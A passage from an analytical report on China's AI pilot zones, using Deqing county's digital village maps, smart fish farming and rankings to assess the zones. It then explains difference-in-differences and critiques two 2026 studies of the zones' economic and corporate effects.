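Deqing's best-known local government project is a digital map of each village. Wusi was the first village in the county to adopt it, and its waste collection shows how the system works. CGTN's *Tech improves delivery of basic services in rural Chinese communities* (2021), written by students at the Communication University of China, describes collector Cai Wenlong's three-hour morning round of 120 households.

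Each household's bin has an identification chip. Cai's three-wheeler carries a sensor, a scale to weigh the rubbish and a camera to photograph it. The data go to the village committee, and households that sort their waste properly earn points, which they can exchange for goods every three months. One resident, Xu Xinying, got three bottles of detergent, three bars of soap and five rolls of bags. Cai said people used to put everything in one bin and now sort it. It is unclear from the article whether software or a person judges the photographs, and therefore how much AI the service uses.

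The same map shows faults around the village. Sun Guowen, the village's Party chief, told Xinhua in *Rural governance gets a digital upgrade in east China* (2023) that it can flag a broken street light, rubbish on the ground or an object hanging from an electricity pole. The system alerts the village's managers, who have to arrange the repair. Residents can also report problems, and the village handled more than 1,700 of their comments in about two years. They can check the committee's accounts in the app too, which Xu Daming, aged 68, said let villagers supervise the committee and strengthened their trust.

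By 2023 all 137 of Deqing's administrative villages had such a map. Jin Bin, the head of the county's data bureau, said the system held nearly 1.3 billion pieces of data in 282 categories, including weather, travel and waste. In Yuyue, a town where many older people had road accidents, officials marked the accident sites on the map, inspected the area more closely and found 35 hazards. This is a sensible use of data, but the number of hazards found does not show whether accidents fell afterwards.

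Wusi may also be better run or better funded than most villages. It regularly receives official visitors, including a foreign delegation in 2025, according to China Daily's *Huzhou's rural development impresses international visitors* (2025). Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how often people in the other 136 villages use the map.

### Smart farming

Pond monitoring seems to be the most widespread farming technology in Deqing. Fish can suffocate at night, when water plants stop producing oxygen, so farmers have to keep watch and switch on aerators. Sensors now monitor about 4,000 fish and shrimp ponds covering more than 2,000 hectares, according to *这场在湖州德清召开的全国会议描绘新图景* in the newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2022). One perch farmer, Hu Huiquan, used to get up five times a night to feed the fish and add oxygen. He said the system let him sleep through the night.

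Other farmers report larger harvests. Shen Yunjian's ponds produced more than 50,000 kilograms of fish in 2020, up from 20,000, according to China Daily's *Digitalization fuels Deqing agriculture, rural revitalization* (2021). Without figures from similar ponds that had no sensors, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the sensors and how much from better feed or more young fish. A company running a vegetable factory forecast 30 to 50 times the output of traditional farming.

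Much of this equipment needs little AI. A sensor can send an alert when oxygen drops below a fixed level without learning anything from data. Zhang Qiming, a snakehead farmer, uses a more elaborate device, an underwater robot less than 50 centimetres long that measures oxygen, acidity and temperature and helps with feeding and inspection. A Zhejiang University team developed it at a research institute in the county. People's Daily's *Digital technologies boost rural economy in E China's Deqing county* (2021) reports that the institute also teaches farmers to sell online. The course may be more useful than the robot to farmers whose main problem is finding buyers.

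### The 2023 ranking and the missing experiments

In 2023 Deqing came first among 117 places in a national evaluation of "digital villages", a programme separate from the pilot zones. China Daily's *Deqing leads nation in digital rural construction* (2023), which relies on local media, says that the county had more than 120 digital applications for rural areas and that broadband reached 98.4% of its villages. These figures describe what the county had installed. The article gives no scoring criteria and does not say whether the figures counted towards the score.

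The ranking is also weak evidence of the pilot zone's effect because Deqing was already ahead. In July 2020, eight months after the approval, China Daily's *Digitalization fuels rural vitalization in Deqing* (2020) reported that the county ranked first nationally for digital technology in farming and rural development. It had also led Zhejiang in agricultural modernisation for five straight years.

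A stronger result is the provincial standard for digital villages, *数字乡村建设规范* (2023), which took effect in March 2023. The county government is listed first among its drafters, ahead of Zhejiang University and others. The standard covers infrastructure, the economy, daily life, government, operation and security, and applies to counties across Zhejiang. A policy test is supposed to produce results like this, but the province's internet office proposed the standard, so the digital-village programme deserves at least as much credit for it as the pilot zone.

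Every pilot zone was supposed to run AI social experiments, but these are harder to find in Deqing. Academic studies of the county take other forms. *Realizing a Rural Sustainable Development through a Digital Village Construction* uses it as a case study of village government. Zheng Yonglan and Ma Mingtao (2025), in *政务大模型驱动乡村治理共同体生成的理论逻辑与实践进路*, draw on the village map to make a mainly theoretical argument that large AI models could help officials coordinate services and help residents take part in decisions. An experiment would have compared villages with and without the map. This was possible while the county was still introducing it, but once all 137 villages had one, Deqing no longer had a control group of its own.

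Independent evidence on privacy and cost comes from other places. Big Data & Society (2026) describes fieldwork in ten villages in Jiande, a rural part of Hangzhou, where an app called Xiangcun Ding gives villagers scores, and argues that such systems combine data collection with moral judgement of residents. Wusi's waste points raise a similar concern on a smaller scale, because the committee can see what each household throws away. The ministry had asked Deqing to promote ethical norms, and an obvious first step would be a rule on who may see the photographs and how long the village keeps them.

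*Dancing with anklets* (Zhou, 2025), a study of an unnamed county in the national digital-village programme, found that the system took a great deal of money and staff time. Deqing may have spent less per village by using one design throughout the county, but someone still has to maintain the sensors and answer the alerts. Xinhua reported that investment in digital farming and villages across Zhejiang reached 13.26 billion yuan in 2022. A poorer county that wanted to copy Deqing would need to know how much of that went to Deqing.

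## How were the zones reviewed, and can their effect be measured?

The 2019 guidelines from China's Ministry of Science and Technology required the government of each pilot zone to write a summary of its work before the end of December each year. The provincial science department reviewed the summary before the government sent it to the ministry, which would then assess the zone "in due course". The guidelines give no date for this assessment, no scoring criteria and no penalty for a poor result.

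Local governments also had to propose policies and practices that other places could use, and the ministry would turn these into national examples. The guidelines call for publicity about "new progress, new results, and new breakthroughs" but don't require anyone to publish the yearly reports or the assessments. The public is therefore more likely to hear about successes than failures, although knowing that a trial failed can be just as useful to a city thinking of copying it.

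General web and news searches found no published assessment of Hangzhou or Deqing as pilot zones. A narrower search of Chinese government records might find one.

Awards from other schemes can't fill this gap. In November 2026 Xinhua described six national bases in Zhejiang for "pilot testing" AI, the stage between the laboratory and full production. Hangzhou hosts at least three of them, for robots, medicine, and culture and tourism. Deqing hosts one for geographic information. The bases train models on an industry's own data, try them out in real settings and turn what works into standards. This resembles the work of a pilot zone, but the bases belong to a separate scheme. Most are in places where the relevant industry was already concentrated, so hosting one is a sign of local strength but doesn't show where that strength came from. Deqing's digital-village ranking and its "excellent"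 provincial rating also come from other schemes.

### New rules in 2020 and a project list in 2022

China's Ministry of Science and Technology replaced the guidelines on 29 September 2020, when 13 places were already pilot zones. It kept the three kinds of trial and the target number of zones, but in the covering notice it told the zones to concentrate on solving major problems in AI research and bringing AI to market. The 2019 notice had put more weight on testing policies and regulations and finding new approaches to government. In the revision, the ministry also called for closer links between research, industry and finance.

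This change probably suited Hangzhou, with its universities and technology companies, better than Deqing, which the ministry had chosen mainly as a place to use AI. It also made success harder to judge. Counting buses or sensors is easier than telling whether a zone has solved a "major problem", because someone must first decide which problems qualify.

The ministry's August 2022 programme of ten AI demonstration settings, which relied mainly on the pilot zones, is the closest thing to the promised selection of practices for national use. The settings included self-driving, farms, courts, factories, homes, education, medical diagnosis and treatment, and supply chains. According to Xinhua, the ministry wanted to build on the results of national research projects and involve the companies that run China's national open platforms for AI. It hoped the projects would support the economy and give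 other places something to copy.

Deqing's self-driving vehicles and Hangzhou's plans for AI in courts and hospitals fit this list, but Xinhua's report names neither place. A successful nomination would have judged one project rather than the whole zone. The ministry promised to publicise only the projects that met its standard, so the programme was not designed to show how many of a zone's projects had failed.

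### How difference-in-differences works

Without an official assessment, the main evidence about the zones' overall effect is statistical. Researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that had a policy with the change in places that did not. In this invented example, the numbers are scores on an index of economic performance.

| | Before | After | Change |
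|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot cities | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Other cities | 80 | 110 | 30 |

Estimated effect = (150 − 100) − (110 − 80) = 20

Comparing the two groups only at the end would overstate the effect as 40 points, because the pilot cities started 20 points ahead. Measuring only the pilot cities' gain would overstate it as 50, because other cities gained 30 points without the title.

The estimate of 20 is correct only if the pilot cities would also have gained 30 points without the title. Statisticians call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can check it directly, because the same cities can't be observed without the policy. If the pilot cities would have gained 45 points anyway, because they had better companies and universities, the title added only 5. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in points or percentages. The other cities grew by 37.5%. At that rate,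 the pilot cities would have reached 137.5, leaving an effect of 12.5.

With many cities and several approval dates, researchers put the same idea into an equation:

Y(i,t) = a + b × D(i,t) + c × Z(i,t) + u(i) + v(t) + e(i,t)

Here Y is the outcome for city i in year t. D is 0 until the city becomes a pilot zone and 1 from then on, so b is the estimated effect of becoming one. Z stands for other measured factors, such as population. The term u covers whatever stays the same about a city, v covers whatever changes for all cities in a given year, and e is the unexplained remainder.

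### Two studies of the zones

*Unlocking Green Growth* (2026), by researchers at three Chinese universities, applies this method to 267 cities from 2007 to 2023. The outcome is "green economic efficiency", a score that compares a city's economic output with the resources it uses and counts pollution against it. The researchers estimate that the policy raised the pilot zones' efficiency by about 13.22%. Their equation uses the score itself, not its logarithm, so the figure may mean 0.1322 points, which would equal 13.22% only for a city with a score of 1.

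The researchers link the gain to changes in industrial structure and to more patents, including green ones. They also found a larger effect in cities where the government wrote more about the environment in its annual reports and where residents searched online more often for "smog". So some of the improvement may have come from local pressure to reduce pollution, although the equation includes a measure of environmental regulation.

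*Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* (2026), from the University of Cyberjaya in Malaysia, covers companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2014 to 2024. Its index combines return on assets with a rating of social and environmental responsibility, and favours companies that do well on both. The estimated effect of the pilot zone title is 0.0196 points, which is about 4.5% of the average score of 0.438, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect is therefore small even if the estimate is right. The study's conclusion gives the increase as 1.96%, confusing points with percentages.

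The responsibility rating is a weak part of this index. The study itself cites evidence that Chinese listed companies have exaggerated their environmental records in their disclosures. If the rating relies on such disclosures, a higher score could reflect better publicity rather than better conduct.

Making companies more profitable and cities cleaner is not close to what the science ministry asked the zones to do. Both can happen without companies using AI or cities testing new rules. To judge the zones as experiments, researchers would need to know how many policy tests worked and whether other cities copied them.

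*Unlocking Green Growth* also cites earlier studies that credit AI policies with gains in innovation, green finance and company research. If those studies use the pilot zones, they all depend on the same 18 approvals, so their combined results are less convincing than they look. If the chosen cities pulled ahead for some other reason, almost any measure of prosperity would appear to show a benefit from the zones.

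### The trouble with choosing strong cities

The ministry chose cities that already had strong AI industries and research, and such cities might have done better than others anyway. *Unlocking Green Growth* acknowledges that the selection was not random. *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* emphasizes regional balance more and describes the zones as a mix of advanced and less advanced AI cities. The ministry did consider geography, but given its entry conditions, even the weaker pilot cities were probably ahead of most of the country.

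Both studies test whether the pilot zones were already pulling ahead before they were designated, and neither finds a significant difference. This is evidence against the zones simply continuing an earlier trend, but it can't rule out something new after 2019 that helped cities with strong AI industries more than others. The boom in large language models, which began in late 2022, is an obvious candidate, because both studies include data from 2023 and a city with many AI engineers would have benefited from the boom even without the designation.

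The researchers also ran placebo tests, in which they assigned the pilot-zone title at random and repeated the calculation. *Unlocking Green Growth* did this 500 times and the company study 1,000 times. The resulting effects clustered around zero, so the real results are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the ministry chose leading cities, while random assignment mostly selects ordinary ones. A tougher test would assign the title only to strong cities that never became pilot zones, such as Nanjing.

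Matching addresses the selection problem more directly, by comparing each pilot zone with a similar place outside the scheme. *Unlocking Green Growth* matches cities on seven characteristics, including population, economic development, urbanisation and finance. None of them measures the strength of a city's AI industry or research, which the ministry was looking for. The researchers accept that matching can't remove the bias completely.

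The company study matches companies instead of cities. It can pair a Hangzhou company with a company elsewhere that looks similar in the data, but the second company still lacks Hangzhou's engineers, universities and investors.

*Unlocking Green Growth* also uses an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a city more likely to get the pilot zone title but affects the outcome in no other way. The researchers use the number of fixed telephones per 100 residents in 1984, multiplied by the current rate of internet use. The estimated effect is still positive, but cities with many telephones in 1984 were probably richer and better connected, and they could be more efficient today for reasons unrelated to AI policy. The researchers concede that they can't rule this out and treat the result as supplementary.

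### What the newer methods fix

Because the ministry approved the zones over almost three years, a standard regression sometimes uses an early zone as the comparison for a later one. Suppose the title adds 10 points every year. When the later zone gains its first 10 points, the early zone gains another 10, so the comparison wrongly shows no effect.

Both studies still find a positive effect when they use newer methods that avoid this error. One of these methods lowers the company study's estimate from 0.0196 to 0.0157. *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* also calculates that the faulty comparisons make up only 3.5% of the weight in its original estimate, while 91.9% comes from comparisons with companies in places that never became zones. The researchers present this as reassurance, and they are right about timing, but it also means the result depends almost entirely on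 comparing places the ministry chose with places it didn't, where the selection problem is worst.

The researchers handled two more problems with company data fairly well. A company may have its registered office in one city and do much of its business in another, so they repeated the analysis without companies that were based outside the zones but had subsidiaries inside them. Companies in the same city also tend to do well or badly at the same time, so a hundred Hangzhou companies don't provide a hundred separate tests of the effect of Hangzhou's title. The researchers therefore grouped the statistical errors by city, and the main result held.

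### The pandemic and the second title

Comparing cities that got the title at different times would be fairer, because the ministry eventually chose all of them. Suzhou, another rich city in the Yangtze River Delta, became a pilot zone in March 2021, so researchers could compare it with Hangzhou before then. But 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was the only full year in which Hangzhou had the title and Suzhou didn't.

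The pandemic complicates the existing studies too. *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* normally counts approvals made after September from the following year, so it treats Hangzhou and Deqing as pilot zones from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Using the actual year of approval doesn't change the main finding, but it counts all of 2019 as a policy year, though the two places were pilot zones for less than three months of it.

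The equation removes any effect the pandemic had on all cities equally, but not effects that differed between cities. Cities with large online businesses may have coped better with lockdowns than cities that depended on factories or tourism. For green efficiency, even the direction of any bias is unclear, because lockdowns reduced both economic output and pollution.

Hangzhou, already a science ministry pilot zone, became an industry ministry application zone in February 2021, so 2020 is the only full year in which it held just the first title. From 2021 onwards, the effects of the two titles can't be separated in yearly data for Hangzhou. They are even harder to separate in Shanghai, which became a pilot zone in the same month that its Pudong district became an application zone.

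Both studies test for the influence of other policies, but not for that of the application zones. *Unlocking Green Growth* allows for Broadband China, a national programme to improve internet access. The company study removes companies affected by the national smart-city and big-data programmes. Adding the application zones to the equation would be a sensible next step, but because the two schemes overlap, there would be few cities from which to estimate their separate effects.

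Because the schemes have similar names, a researcher could also take the cities from one and the dates from the other, and so measure the effect of neither. These two studies avoid that mistake by using the science ministry's approvals.

### From an average to Hangzhou and Deqing

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not show how the pilot-zone title affected Hangzhou. The two studies give conflicting hints about whether the effect there was larger or smaller than average. *Unlocking Green Growth* found stronger effects in inland cities, and Hangzhou is in a coastal province. *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Sustainability* found a clear effect in regions with well-developed digital finance and no significant effect elsewhere. Hangzhou, the home of Alipay, is probably in a region with well-developed digital finance. Both findings could be true, since the studies measure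 different things.

A study of Hangzhou alone could use a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of cities without the pilot-zone title, chosen to match Hangzhou's trend before 2019. Researchers would then check whether Hangzhou diverged from that combination afterwards. The method needs figures defined the same way in every city and every year, which rules out Hangzhou's AI revenue as currently reported. Hangzhou would also be difficult to match because it has Alibaba.

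Deqing's effect is even harder to isolate in the data. *Unlocking Green Growth* covers 267 prefecture-level cities, so the county can appear only as part of Huzhou. Counting all of Huzhou as a pilot zone would dilute any effect with results from districts and counties that never had the title, but treating it as an ordinary city would put a pilot zone in the comparison group. The company study could include listed companies registered in Deqing, but their profits would not show whether people rode the driverless buses or whether fish farmers earned more.

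A county-level study would be more useful. It could compare farm incomes, road accidents or the cost of village services in Deqing and similar counties, such as Anji, before and after 2019. Researchers would still have to allow for Deqing's early lead in mapping and digital services, and for the other national programmes that paid for or promoted the same projects.
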